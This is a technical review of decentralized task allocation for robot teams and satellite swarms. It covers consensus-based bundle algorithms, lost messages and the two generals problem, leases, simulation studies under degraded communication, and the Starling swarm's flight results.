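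The simulations are more encouraging than the theory. With six agents and up to 50 tasks, each worth 50 minus the fuel used, capped bids scored much higher than bids based on distance from the start. They did about as well as a central planner making greedy awards with the true scores. The same was true in a test with 60 tasks and uncertain travel times. The proof applies only if an agent gets the same score whenever it repeats a calculation, so agents that estimate scores from random samples must reuse the same samples.

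Bid capping is still in use. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies it to satellites whose scores come from an optimiser and don't reliably have diminishing marginal gain. To save time, each satellite stops after one round without new messages or after a set number of rounds. The limit on rounds ensures that the process ends, but the satellites may not have agreed by then.

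Tasks can also depend on what other agents do. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) extends CBBA to tasks that have value only if another task has been assigned. An agent can bid optimistically, before the other task is assigned, or pessimistically, only afterwards. *Consensus-Based Dynamic Task Allocation for Multi-Robot System Considering Payloads Consumption* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses tasks that need several robots whose supplies run down. The robots share a record of what each will contribute, and a faster robot can replace the slowest member of a group.

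### Agents that keep their own time

The original algorithm needs all agents to exchange messages at the same time. Johnson and colleagues found this hard with real radios. Exchanging messages at fixed intervals wastes time if the intervals are long and shuts out slow agents if they are short. If every agent waits for all the others to reply, one lost connection can delay the whole team.

In the asynchronous version, each agent builds its bundle and handles messages on its own schedule. Messages may therefore arrive late or out of order, so each agent timestamps its bids. The rules also specify when an agent should pass a message on. For example, if the winner of a task receives a lower bid from another agent, it resends its own bid with a new timestamp to confirm that the bid still stands.

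In a test with eight agents and 35 tasks, the agents sent 956 messages, most of them in the first tenth of a second. When the team started with ten tasks and a new one appeared every 0.2 seconds, each new task caused about 50 messages, and then the network went quiet. With a new task every 0.05 seconds, the network was hardly ever quiet, but the traffic did not keep growing.

The agents in a team that keeps receiving tasks may never all have finished bidding at the same time. Each agent therefore has to judge for itself that its bundle is settled, which it does after hearing nothing relevant for longer than a set time. Designers can estimate that time from earlier runs. Agreement is then probable but not certain, because a broken link also produces silence. An agent that discovers an urgent task nearby can drop its whole bundle and rebuild it without making the rest of the team start again.

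Other variants reduce the number of messages. In the version by Sao and colleagues, agents still work in step, but each sends its lists only when a bid or winner in them has changed. In simulations with 5 to 50 agents, this cut transmissions by up to 52% without changing the allocation. The result assumes that messages arrive. In ordinary CBBA, agents resend their lists every round, which can make up for a lost message. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* describes a variant that groups robots by location and has a leader from each group settle conflicts with the other groups.

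### Performance Impact

Zhao, Meng and Chung (2016), in *A Heuristic Distributed Task Allocation Method for Multivehicle Multitask Problems*, kept the exchange of records but replaced the bids. In their method, Performance Impact, each robot reports a task's significance, which is the cost it would save by dropping the task from its current route. Another robot should take over the task if adding it to its own route would cost less than the first robot would save.

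This method finds the best split in the first two-robot example when the robots compare distances. Both robots begin by claiming both tasks. Robot 1's route is 13 long, and it would save 8 by dropping x or 9 by dropping y. Robot 2's route is 14 long, and it would save 9 by dropping y but nothing by dropping x, which it passes on the way. Robot 2's figure for x is lower, so robot 1 drops x. The robots tie on y, and the tie goes to robot 2. But robot 1 recalculates before giving up y. Its trip to y is only 5 long without x, so it keeps y and reports the new figure. In the next exchange, robot 1's 5 is lower than robot 2's 9, so robot 2 drops y. Robot 1 goes to y and robot 2 to x, for a total distance of 10.

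CBBA cannot correct itself in this way because its bids depend on the order in which an agent claimed its tasks. But a task's significance depends only on the current route, so a robot that loses one task can keep the later ones and recalculate their significance. For the same reason, a team can use significance to improve an allocation from another source.

The argument that Performance Impact eventually stops is less complete. Zhao and colleagues reason that every transfer lowers the total cost, so the transfers must end. That holds if the robots move one task at a time using current figures. In practice they change their lists at the same time, sometimes using old figures, and the paper gives no limit on the number of rounds like the one for CBBA. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) reports that both Performance Impact and asynchronous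 CBBA became less reliable as radio conditions worsened.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, Performance Impact, with ordinary CBBA in simulated rescues, where some vehicles carried food, others carried medicine, and each survivor had a deadline. They ran ten random scenarios at each of six sizes, from 6 vehicles and 12 survivors to 16 vehicles and 32 survivors. The vehicles were linked in a row, and each could communicate only with its neighbours. CBBA reached everyone in time in only two of the 60 scenarios. Performance Impact did so more often, although in some scenarios it was impossible to reach everyone in time. In one, a survivor needed medicine within 70 seconds and the nearest suitable vehicle was 181 seconds away.

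Performance Impact can also get stuck at an allocation that no single transfer improves, even though a better allocation exists. Whitbrook, Meng and Chung, in *Reliable, Distributed Scheduling and Rescheduling for Time-Critical, Multiagent Systems*, treat this as one of the method's two main weaknesses, along with its inability to revise a schedule when circumstances change.

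## What lost messages do to an allocation

The guarantees for sequential auctions and for the bundle algorithm depend on messages arriving. Distance, hills, interference or jamming often stop radio messages between robots. A robot that gets no reply can't tell whether its message or the reply was lost. No protocol can remove that doubt completely, so a designer has to decide in advance which mistake the team should risk.

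### The two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the difficulty in 1978 with a story about two generals. Their divisions are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If the divisions attack together they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general has planned an attack yet, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured.

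Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider a case in which every message between the generals arrives. General A proposes an attack at dawn. B receives the proposal, but A doesn't know that, so B sends an acknowledgement. A receives it, but B doesn't know whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A doesn't know whether B received that message.

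Longer exchanges don't help. The proof, which Halpern and Moses give as an induction, takes five steps:

1. If no message arrives, B never learns of the plan, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose some protocol does sometimes lead to a joint attack and never lets one general attack alone. Of all the ways it can lead to a joint attack, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
3. Now let the last of those messages go missing, along with anything sent after it. Its sender can't tell the difference and still attacks.
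4. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other general must attack too, without having received the message.
5. The generals have now attacked together with one message fewer, which contradicts step 2. So no such protocol exists.

The same argument applies to handing over a task. Suppose robot 1 holds a task and offers it to robot 2, and exactly one of them must do it, whichever messages are lost. Take any successful handover and remove its last message. The sender of that message behaves as before, so the receiver must too, and the handover still succeeds with one message fewer. Repeating this leads to a handover with no messages, which is impossible because robot 1 must keep the task if nothing arrives.

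Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what each side knows. After the first message arrives, B knows the plan. After the reply arrives, A knows that B knows. Each message that arrives adds at most one such level, but a guaranteed joint attack needs infinitely many levels, which they call common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* restates their general theorem that if delivery is not guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

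Agents can still have common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning every licensed driver knows and expects other drivers to know. An operator can give robots common knowledge by loading the same rule into all of them before they leave, such as "if you have heard nothing by noon, robot 1 does task x".

The theorem also allows weaker kinds of agreement. If each message has a 25% chance of being lost, independently of the others, and an agent sends ten copies, all ten will be lost only about once in a million tries. Halpern and Moses show that agents can often guarantee that they will act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other, even when they can't guarantee that they will act at the same moment. A team can also rule out one of the two errors in a handover. If robot 1 gives up the task before offering it, the two robots never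 duplicate it. If robot 1 keeps the task until it receives an acknowledgement, the task is never orphaned, as long as robot 2 doesn't break down.

### One lost award

An example with two robots on a line shows the consequences of each choice. Robot 1 is at 0 and holds both tasks, x at 4 and y at −5. Robot 2 is at 9. Robot 1 awards x to robot 2, which would cut the total distance travelled from 13 to 10, but receives no reply.

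| What went missing | Robot 1 assumes the award arrived | Robot 1 assumes it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The award | Robot 1 travels 5 to y, and nobody visits x | Robot 1 visits both tasks, for a total of 13 |
| The acknowledgement | Robot 1 visits y and robot 2 visits x, for a total of 10 | Both robots visit x, for a total of 18 |

The silence tells robot 1 little about which row it is in. If each message goes missing with probability p, the award is lost with probability p, and the award arrives but the acknowledgement is lost with probability (1 − p)p. After a silence, the chance that the award was lost is therefore

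p / (p + (1 − p)p) = 1 / (2 − p).

Suppose robot 1 hands task x to robot 2 and receives no acknowledgement. Either the handover message or the acknowledgement was lost. If every message is equally likely to be lost, independently of the others, the chance that robot 2 never received the handover is 57% when a quarter of messages go missing and 67% when half do. At 25% loss, robot 1 should keep x unless having both robots do the task would be more than a third worse than having neither do it.

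Resending the award changes the odds that robot 2 has received the task. Suppose robot 1 sends the award five times, robot 2 acknowledges every copy it receives, and robot 1 still hears nothing. If 25% of messages are lost, this happens 1.6% of the time, but all five awards go missing only 0.1% of the time. The chance that robot 2 has received the task is therefore about 94%. This assumes that losses are independent. If a hill has come between the robots and blocked all five awards, robot 1 also hears nothing, but it should conclude that robot 2 has not received the task.

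An orphan is usually the worse error if the work is urgent and a second visit wastes only fuel, as when drones look for survivors or check a report of smoke. A duplicate is worse if doing the job twice causes damage or uses up something scarce. Two robots might enter a tunnel with room for one, or use the team's only two fire extinguishers on the same small fire. Either error can be dangerous when robots deliver medicine, since the patient may get no dose or a double one. For such tasks, it helps if the second robot checks on arrival whether the first has already been there.

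Robot 1 can also leave the doubtful task, x, until last. Visiting y first lengthens its route from 13 to 14, but an acknowledgement for x may arrive during the trip to y.

Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication Limited Environments*, chose to risk duplicate visits. In their auctions, an auctioneer that gets no acknowledgement of an award visits the place itself. If the award arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, two robots go there. They compared six auctions in simulation, on links ranging from perfect to useless, and also flew real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed about equally well on perfect links but got worse in different ways as the links failed, so the best auction depended on link quality. One that did relatively well on poor links generalises an earlier auction in which robots estimate their routes from short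 networks linking the tasks. In auctions with several rounds, repeating earlier awards in later rounds generally helped.

### Leases

A robot may also accept a task and then break down or drive out of range. In the drone system by Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues, only a request's owner can pass it on, so if a drone crashes, no other drone can take over its requests.

A lease is a claim on a task that avoids this by expiring at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file could use its copy without checking with the server, and the server could not change the file until the workstation agreed or the lease expired. If the workstation became unreachable, the server had to wait at most ten seconds.

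Suppose robot 1 leases task x to robot 2 for 60 seconds, and their clocks can drift apart by up to 1 second in that time. If both counted to 60 and robot 2's clock ran slower, robot 2 could still be working on x for up to a second after robot 1 had given it to another robot. *Bodega* (2025), which uses leases to keep copies of a database consistent, describes the usual remedy, in which the holder stops early by the maximum drift and the grantor waits longer by the same amount. Robot 2 stops when its clock reads 59, and robot 1 reassigns x when its own reads 61. In the worst case, robot 1's clock reads 60 when robot 2 stops, one second before robot 1 reassigns x.

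Message delay can break this rule. If the lease takes 5 seconds to arrive and robot 2 starts counting only then, robot 2 may continue until robot 1's clock reads 65, which is 4 seconds after robot 1 reassigned the task. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term to allow for the delay:

holder's term = granted term − message delay − allowance for clock error

In this case robot 2 may hold the task for 60 − 5 − 1 = 54 seconds after the lease arrives, but it has to know the longest possible delay. It doesn't need to know this if it starts its timer when it asks for the lease, because robot 1 cannot have granted the lease any earlier. *LeaseGuard* (2025), another database design, relies on a similar ordering. The leading server starts timing each entry before any other server can copy it, so the leader's timer always runs out first.

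Renewals can also be lost. Each needs a request and a reply, so if 25% of messages are lost, an attempt succeeds about 56% of the time. If robot 2 has time for three attempts, there is about an 8% chance that lost messages alone will make it lose the lease. With six attempts, the chance falls below 1%. These lapses waste time but are safe, since robot 2 stops before robot 1 reassigns the task.

A longer lease needs fewer renewals, but the team waits longer when the holder really has failed. Gray and Cheriton found that for a file used by one workstation at a time, ten-second leases cut checking traffic to about a tenth of what it was without leases, and longer leases reduced it only slightly more. Robots that take minutes to reach a task may need longer terms.

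Leases can prevent two robots from holding a task at the same time, but not from doing it one after the other. This limit matters more for physical work than for files. If robot 2 delivers medicine after 50 seconds and its report is lost, robot 1 will send another robot with a second dose once the lease runs out. The holder must also be able to stop in time. A drone that is lowering a load when its lease ends may need another ten seconds to back away safely, so the lease has to allow for that time.

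### When the network splits

A network has split when the robots form groups that cannot reach each other, even through other robots. Resending messages does not help until the split ends. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that consensus methods cannot reach agreement across a split, and that there is no limit on how long they may take in a network that keeps changing, even if it never splits. They mention a team of drones tracking the edge of a fire, where each drone keeps watching its old section until the team agrees on new ones. This works because the edge moves slowly.

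The effect of a network split on leases depends on which robot grants them. Suppose robot 1 grants all the leases in a team of five. If robot 2 drifts out of range, robot 2 stops work when its clock reads 59, and robot 1 can reassign its task two seconds later. But if robot 1 loses contact, the other four must all stop when their leases run out, even though they still work and can reach each other.

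The team can instead require a majority to approve each lease. With five robots, a majority is three, and two separate groups can't both have three, so at most one group can grant leases. If the team splits into three and two, the group of three can gradually take over all the tasks, and the other two robots stop. If it splits into two, two and one, no group has a majority, and all work stops until contact returns. Requiring a majority therefore prevents two robots from holding the same task, but risks leaving tasks with no robot. A team searching for survivors might do better to let every group continue, even if some places are searched twice.

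Programmers have made subtle mistakes with such leases. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examines two systems that grant leases by vote and finds several ways in which two machines can own the same lease at once:

- Both systems count replies without checking who sent them, so a reply that arrives twice counts as two votes. In a team of five, a robot could reach three votes with its own and one other.
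- Both time their leases with wall clocks, which can jump when someone corrects the time. If the holder's clock goes back ten seconds, it keeps the lease ten seconds too long. The operating systems also offered clocks that never run backwards, but neither system used them.
- Machines other than the owner subtract half a second from the remaining time to allow for delay. This is safe only if the message takes less than half a second to arrive.
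- A request left over from an abandoned attempt can overwrite a rival's valid lease.

A model checker is a program that searches the states a protocol can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. In the case of the leftover request, a model checker found two owners of one lease within 36 states. The clocks in that run were perfect, so a wider margin for clock error would not have prevented this.

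A change of leader causes another difficulty, because the new leader has to know when the old one's lease ends. *LeaseGuard* gives an example with three successive leaders. The second and third each measure the first leader's lease from when they last copied one of its entries, which may be at different times. The third decides that the lease has ended and starts making changes, while the second still relies on it and answers requests with outdated data. To prevent this, the servers need clocks with a known maximum error, so that they can compare times directly instead of relying on timers alone.

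### Six methods on a failing network

Lott and Honary tested how much message loss harms real allocation methods. In their simulations, published in September 2026, four identical robots start along one edge of an empty 19 × 19 grid and have to visit ten targets, whose positions they all know. The study compares six ways of dividing the targets:

- CBAA, in which robots bid on one target at a time and agree on the best bid;
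- ACBBA, the asynchronous bundle algorithm;
- PI, the Performance Impact method;
- HIPC (Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus), in which each robot plans for itself and for the teammates it can predict, and then exchanges plans with them;
- DMCHBA (Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm), in which each robot works out the assignment for the whole team with the Hungarian method, counting each robot several times so that it can take several targets;
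- DGA (Decentralized Genetic Algorithm), in which each robot repeatedly varies and recombines complete team plans, keeps the best ones and shares its improvements.

The simulations covered 500 layouts and 25 communication conditions. One condition had no message losses, and the other 24 combined eight levels of severity with three kinds of loss: independent losses, bursts, and losses that grow more likely with distance. HIPC, PI and DGA ran separately for each of the two goals, MinMax and MinSum. There were 112,500 simulations in total.

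Resending helps less when losses come in bursts. In the burst model at 25% average loss, a bad spell on a link lasts nearly seven messages on average, so five copies sent one after another are all lost about 13% of the time, compared with 0.1% when losses are independent.

These are the average distances, in grid steps, over the 24 conditions with losses:

| Method | Longest route (MinMax) | Total distance (MinSum) |
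|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 |

PI suffered most on total distance. Without losses it had the third-lowest total, at 62.5 steps, but with losses it had the highest.

Nearly all the harm from lost messages in these missions is wasted travel. A robot drops a target only after visiting it or receiving a report that a teammate has reached it, and a mission ends only when the robots have visited every target. A lost report can therefore send a second robot to the same target, but it can't leave a target permanently unvisited. When the goal was the lowest total distance and messages were lost, robots using PI made an average of 3.4 repeat visits per mission, compared with 1.3 for HIPC and 1.2 for DGA. The methods' ranking could be different in a mission with deadlines or tasks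 that are dangerous to repeat.

### Agreeing before anyone moves

In a separate test, Lott and Honary checked whether the robots could settle the whole allocation before setting off. They left out CBAA, which assigns only one target at a time, and gave the other five methods 100 problems with ten targets each. They counted an allocation as complete if every target appeared exactly once in the robots' routes, and as stable if it stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds of messages. Each attempt ran for at most 500 rounds.

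| Method | Complete, no loss | Stable, no loss | Complete, 50% loss | Stable, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| PI | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| DGA | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ACBBA and PI often reached a complete allocation and then lost it. For ACBBA, part of the reason is probably that its robots sent only the entries that had changed. If such a message went missing, nothing prompted the sender to repeat it until something changed again. Ordinary CBBA uses more messages but repeats every entry in every round. The version in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* is a compromise in which robots negotiate mainly when something important happens, but a timer also triggers negotiation after a quiet period. That period gets shorter when there are more conflicts.

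DGA had a different problem because its robots send whole plans in pieces, and a robot can use a plan only if every piece arrives. If a plan had four pieces, only one plan in sixteen would get through at 50% loss. Yet in the missions, the longest route taken by any robot was shorter on average with DGA than with the other methods. This is possible because robots on a mission keep revising their plans as they move, so a conflict between plans only makes them take some extra steps. The second test matters more for a team that must settle its allocation before its members lose contact.

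DMCHBA got a perfect score because all four robots ran the same calculation on the same list of targets and starting positions. They reached the same answer without sending any allocation messages, so network losses couldn't affect it. The identical inputs served the same purpose as the rule loaded before departure in the generals' problem. The score therefore reflects coordination between agents with matching information and doesn't measure how well they recover when their information differs. During the missions, DMCHBA's robots depended on reports from teammates, and some of those were lost. Their average longest route rose from 22.1 steps without losses to 24.9 with 40% independent loss, and they made 1.7 repeat visits per mission across the conditions with losses.

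HIPC's robots sent messages in this test, but half were lost. The robots also started from identical information, so each could probably predict its teammates' plans correctly and needed the messages only as a check. If teammates repeatedly depart from a robot's predictions, the robot stops planning for them but still respects their claims. This safeguard was little needed in the test with stationary robots and a complete list of targets.

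Lott and Honary also assumed that collision warnings are never lost. Before each move, a robot announces the square it is about to enter, and this message always arrives, with only a short delay. This separates the effect of loss on allocation from its effect on safety, but it means the simulations can't show how often two robots with conflicting plans would collide if the warnings failed too. That could happen with real robots, which may have to send warnings and allocation messages over the same radio.

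### Claiming fewer tasks at a time

Engineers usually choose an algorithm's settings on a good network and keep them when the network gets worse. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested this practice for bundle length, the number of future tasks that a robot may claim at once. They ran ACBBA, PI and HIPC on 300 layouts with ten targets, using bundle lengths from 1 to 12, first with no message loss and then with each message having an independent 25% chance of being lost.

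When no messages were lost, longer bundles reduced the total distance but divided the work less evenly. For ACBBA, going from bundles of 1 task to bundles of 12 cut the total distance from 80.9 steps to 65.6, while the longest route grew from 23.4 to 34.1. All three methods had their shortest total distance at 12 tasks.

With a quarter of messages missing, the best setting for total distance fell to 2 for ACBBA and PI. Teams that kept the old setting of 12 travelled 14.4% further in total with ACBBA and 7.2% further with PI. Their longest routes were also 30.0% and 41.8% longer, respectively, so long bundles no longer helped on either measure. Smaller tests with 5 and 20 targets showed the same shift from long bundles to short ones.

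The likely reason is that a robot with a long bundle makes more claims that can go out of date. If it holds twelve tasks and misses a message that a teammate has taken three of them, it may plan its route around places it doesn't need to visit. A robot with two tasks has less to get wrong and soon bids again with newer information. The study didn't count outdated claims directly, but HIPC's results fit this explanation. Its robots predict part of the allocation, and long bundles remained best for them under message loss, with almost no difference between 8 tasks and 12.

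## How satellites share observations and decide who moves

In the robot simulations, messages could be lost, but sending them used no energy. A small satellite powers its radio and instruments from the same battery, so every bid leaves it with less energy for work. *Robustness of Market-based Task Allocation in a Distributed Satellite System* (van der Horst, Noble and Tatnall, 2009) tested whether auctions are still worthwhile under that constraint by simulating a swarm of 100 satellites with one owner. The satellites formed a ten-by-ten grid, and each could communicate only with its immediate neighbours.

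### A market or a controller

Nine of the satellites received tasks from the ground and auctioned them to the other 91. The lowest bid won, and a satellite's bid depended on its battery:

bid = task size × full charge / remaining charge

Every satellite that relayed a bid raised it by 20%, and the lowest bid won. For a task of size 2, a fully charged satellite bids 2 and a half-charged one bids 4. If the fully charged satellite is far away, three relays raise its bid to 3.46, which still beats a half-charged satellite next to the auctioneer. A fourth relay raises it to 4.15, and the half-charged satellite wins. The markup therefore keeps work close to the auctioneer until the batteries there run low.

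The alternative was a controller in the middle of the grid that knew every battery level and gave each task to the satellite with the most charge. The paper compares both methods with an imaginary controller that could reach any satellite without using any resources. The market assigned 76.9% as many tasks as this ideal. The realistic controller assigned fewer, 68.9%, because its tasks had to travel further on average. When each satellite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each day, the controller's swarm fell to half its original output after 360 days, or 525 days if the controller could not fail, while the market's swarm took 605 days.

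It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from bidding. The market had nine entry points while the controller had one, and van der Horst and colleagues attribute the market's robustness partly to those entry points. The controller also ignored distance when it chose a satellite, even though distance was what drained the swarm's energy. However, it got its information about the batteries without using any resources to collect it.

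*Distributed and Centralized Task Allocation*, a follow-up by van der Horst and Noble (2010), counted the energy the controller used to gather that information. This time 225 satellites had to complete 40 tasks, each with five stages that needed different skills. The controller polled every satellite at regular intervals, while each auction reached only the satellites within a set number of relays. At one of the failure rates tested, completing 39 of the 40 tasks took about 610 units of energy with auctions and 1,500 with the controller.

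The controller's disadvantage grows with the size of the swarm. Each round of polling has to reach all n satellites, and in the worst case a message passes through nearly all the others, so the amount of communication rises with n². The communication an auction needs depends only on how many satellites are within its range. With the settings in this example, the controller needed less communication than auctions for swarms of fewer than about 16 satellites. Van der Horst and Noble stress that 16 is not a general threshold. Gerkey and Matarić's estimate was much higher: they thought central planning was probably better for up to about 200 robots. The controller also does better when satellites are reliable, since it can poll them less often. When no satellites failed, it completed every task, but auctions with the shortest ranges did not.

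In all these simulations, the satellites' bids honestly reflected their battery charge. Van der Horst (2012), in *Market-based Task Allocation in Distributed Satellite Systems*, also simulated satellites that set prices to maximize their own earnings, as they might if they had different owners. In a network where every satellite could reach every other, these profit-seekers completed an average of 1,372 of 1,500 tasks, compared with 1,419 for honest bidders. Even satellites that bid at random did better, with 1,402. A profit-seeker that won a task learned the going price, which helped it keep winning until its battery was empty. Meanwhile, idle satellites with full batteries could not store any more solar energy. The gap widened in sparse networks, where a satellite with an empty battery could also cut off others that relied on it to relay messages.

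The satellites in these tests kept fixed positions relative to one another. Van der Horst and Noble (2012) put them on realistic orbits in *Task allocation in networks of satellites with Keplerian dynamics* and found that the auctions were not significantly less effective.

### The same calculation on every satellite

NASA tried a different method in orbit with Starling, a swarm of four satellites that launched in July 2023 and completed its primary mission in May 2024. Its Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy software let the satellites choose which GPS satellites to listen to without holding auctions. The ionosphere, a layer of charged gas around the Earth, delays GPS signals by an amount that depends on their frequency, so a receiver that picks up two frequencies can estimate how many electrons lie between it and the GPS satellite. The software limited each Starling satellite to a few GPS satellites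 at a time (four in the published examples), so the swarm had to divide them up.

Adams, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats about once a second:

1. Each satellite lists the GPS satellites it can see and calculates a reward for observing each one.
2. It sends this information to the others over the crosslink, the radio link between the satellites.
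3. It combines its own figures with those it has received and works out the best assignment for the whole swarm.
4. It observes the GPS satellites that its own solution assigns to it.

An assignment's score has three parts:

score = α × [β × explore + (1 − β) × exploit] + (1 − α) × coverage

The explore part favours distant GPS satellites, and the exploit part favours those whose signals pass through the most electrons. The coverage part adds a fixed reward for each GPS satellite that at least one member of the swarm observes. Operators set α and β between 0 and 1. A high β suits broad features of the ionosphere, while a low β makes the swarm concentrate on small, short-lived ones.

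Satellites with identical information make identical plans, like the robots in Lott and Honary's test that all ran the same calculation, so they don't bargain over the result. But each satellite's view of the sky keeps changing, and the others may still be using its previous message. One second of flight data from 22 March 2024 shows the consequences. The numbers identify GPS satellites.

| Plan calculated by | Starling-2's share | Starling-3's share | Starling-4's share |
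|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-2 | 7, 21, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 17 | 3, 4, 6, 22 |
| Starling-3 | 17, 21, 27, 30 | 7, 8, 9, 14 | 3, 4, 6, 22 |
| Starling-4 | 7, 21, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 17 | 3, 4, 6, 22 |

Each row is a sensible plan that uses all 12 channels without repeating a GPS satellite. But Starling-2 followed its share of the first row and Starling-3 followed its share of the second, so both observed GPS satellite 7 and neither observed 17. Agreement between two of the three satellites didn't prevent this, because the third acted on its own plan. Four minutes later, GPS satellite 8 became an orphaned task because Starling-3 and Starling-4 each calculated that the other would observe it.

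*Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,709 one-second cycles over about an hour and a half. The three participating satellites had identical plans in only 893 of them (33%), and agreement often lasted only a few seconds. They still easily beat the mission's target, which was to agree again within five minutes of a disagreement. They took 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at worst.

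Adams and colleagues report that the agreed plan covered every visible GPS satellite in 689 of the 893 cycles. The swarm therefore had an agreed plan with full coverage about a quarter of the time. Full coverage was not always possible because the GPS satellites in view sometimes outnumbered the channels available to observe them.

Much of the disagreement likely arose because the rewards and the lists of visible GPS satellites changed faster than the swarm could settle on a plan. Lost messages probably don't explain most of it, since the satellites were usually in direct radio range of each other and Miller and colleagues put the network's reliability at typically well over 90%.

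The disagreements did little harm because the channel limit was artificial. Each satellite recorded all the GPS signals it received and sent the full data to the ground, where the team compared the swarm's choices with the best possible ones. Disagreements might do more harm in a real division of work, because a satellite that needs a minute to turn its camera, or that has just fired a thruster, can't correct a mistaken plan one second later.

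### Faults in flight

Only three of the four satellites took part in the autonomy experiment. A propulsion leak lowered Starling-1's orbit and left it more than 3,000 km from the others. The gap later closed, but a radio fault limited what operators could upload to Starling-1 from the ground. The other satellites could pass it files over the crosslink, but not reliably above about 50 KB, and it never received the software update it needed.

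Another experiment was supposed to keep the swarm in formation using manoeuvres planned on board. Operators would check each plan for possible collisions before approving it. A preset limit of 0.6 m/s blocked the first plan, which required a total velocity change of 4.56 m/s. Weeks later, the team found an error in how the navigation software converted between coordinate frames. They could not fix it, so they switched to position data directly from the GPS receiver. The plans then met the limits, but in a rehearsal the software sent the thruster commands at the wrong times.

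The swarm did not carry out any of these plans during the primary mission. An overview that NASA revised in March 2026 says the experiment executed manoeuvres, but the flight results contradict this. *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, a presentation by Benz, the extended mission's manager, also says the timing fault prevented the manoeuvres.

The autonomy software also required a lot of work on the ground. Each week, according to Adams and colleagues, the team prepared command schedules, had them checked and uploaded them for a two-day run. Each satellite's schedule could contain more than 300 commands. Moving the schedules by 15 minutes during a rehearsal took so much effort that the team wrote a tool to do it. According to Benz, the experiment missed its target for reducing the number of commands.

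The extended mission addressed some of these problems. In the summer of 2025, the satellites gained control of their own crosslink radios. According to NASA, when one satellite detected a spike in ionospheric density, it switched on its radio and sent the data to the others, and the swarm then drew up a joint observation plan. The team reported in August 2026 that the satellites had repeatedly exchanged 10 MB files, 200 times the old practical limit, by resending any pieces that failed to arrive. The files arrived intact despite network interruptions of up to an hour.

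### How two careful satellites can steer into each other

The Starling satellites disagree for a few seconds at a time, but they share an owner and keep exchanging information. Satellites with different owners may have no information about each other's plans. This gap matters most in a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit.

Suppose two satellites are due to pass within 50 m of each other. Each assumes the other will stay on course and calculates that it should climb 1 km. Both climb, and they again pass within 50 m. Either manoeuvre alone would have been safe. Making one operator responsible for avoiding the collision is not enough to prevent this, because the other satellite may climb at the same moment for routine orbit maintenance.

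Debris is easier to avoid because it doesn't steer. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Starlink, SpaceX's large fleet of internet satellites, avoids it. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron screens the trajectories that operators submit against its catalogue of tracked objects. Starlink requests results for a large volume of space around each satellite, so the satellite receives a map of its surroundings as well as a list of immediate dangers. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and checks its planned path for the next 48 hours against this map.

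The same method can work near satellites that people steer from the ground, if their operators give enough notice. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres between the two fleets. NASA shares its satellites' planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them afterwards.

Two fleets that both react quickly cannot give enough notice for screening. A Starlink satellite usually manoeuvres within about five hours of settling its plan, or within about one hour if it is raising or lowering its orbit. Suppose screenings run at midnight and 8:00. One satellite settles on a manoeuvre at 1:00 and performs it at 6:00, while another settles on one at 2:00 and performs it at 7:00. Both have moved before the 8:00 screening can check their plans. Newman and Hejduk (2024) say in *Automating Maneuvers* that self-steering satellites need to allow 16 hours for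 screening, in case a plan misses one round and has to wait for the next. This would make the satellites safer, but they would lose much of the speed automation was meant to provide.

### Submitting a trajectory

This became a practical problem when NASA booked a shared launch for Starling that would have put it at an altitude of 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink fleet. NASA negotiated a slightly higher orbit, and from 2021 it worked with SpaceX and other partners on a way for the two fleets to coordinate.

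One solution is a hub on the ground that stores the latest planned trajectory of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new trajectory, the hub compares it with all the others and has to return the results in less than a minute. Speed matters most to operators who aren't in continuous contact with their satellites, because they need to download a plan, have it screened and send back the results during a single pass over a ground station.

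Operators can submit a trajectory in three ways:

| Type | Meaning | Does it replace the trajectory on record? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is exploring an option | No | Only the submitting operator |
| Candidate-definitive | The operator will use it if screening finds no conjunction above a risk level it has chosen | Only if it passes | Both operators if it passes, otherwise only the submitter |
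| Definitive | The operator intends to fly it whatever the results | Yes | Both operators |

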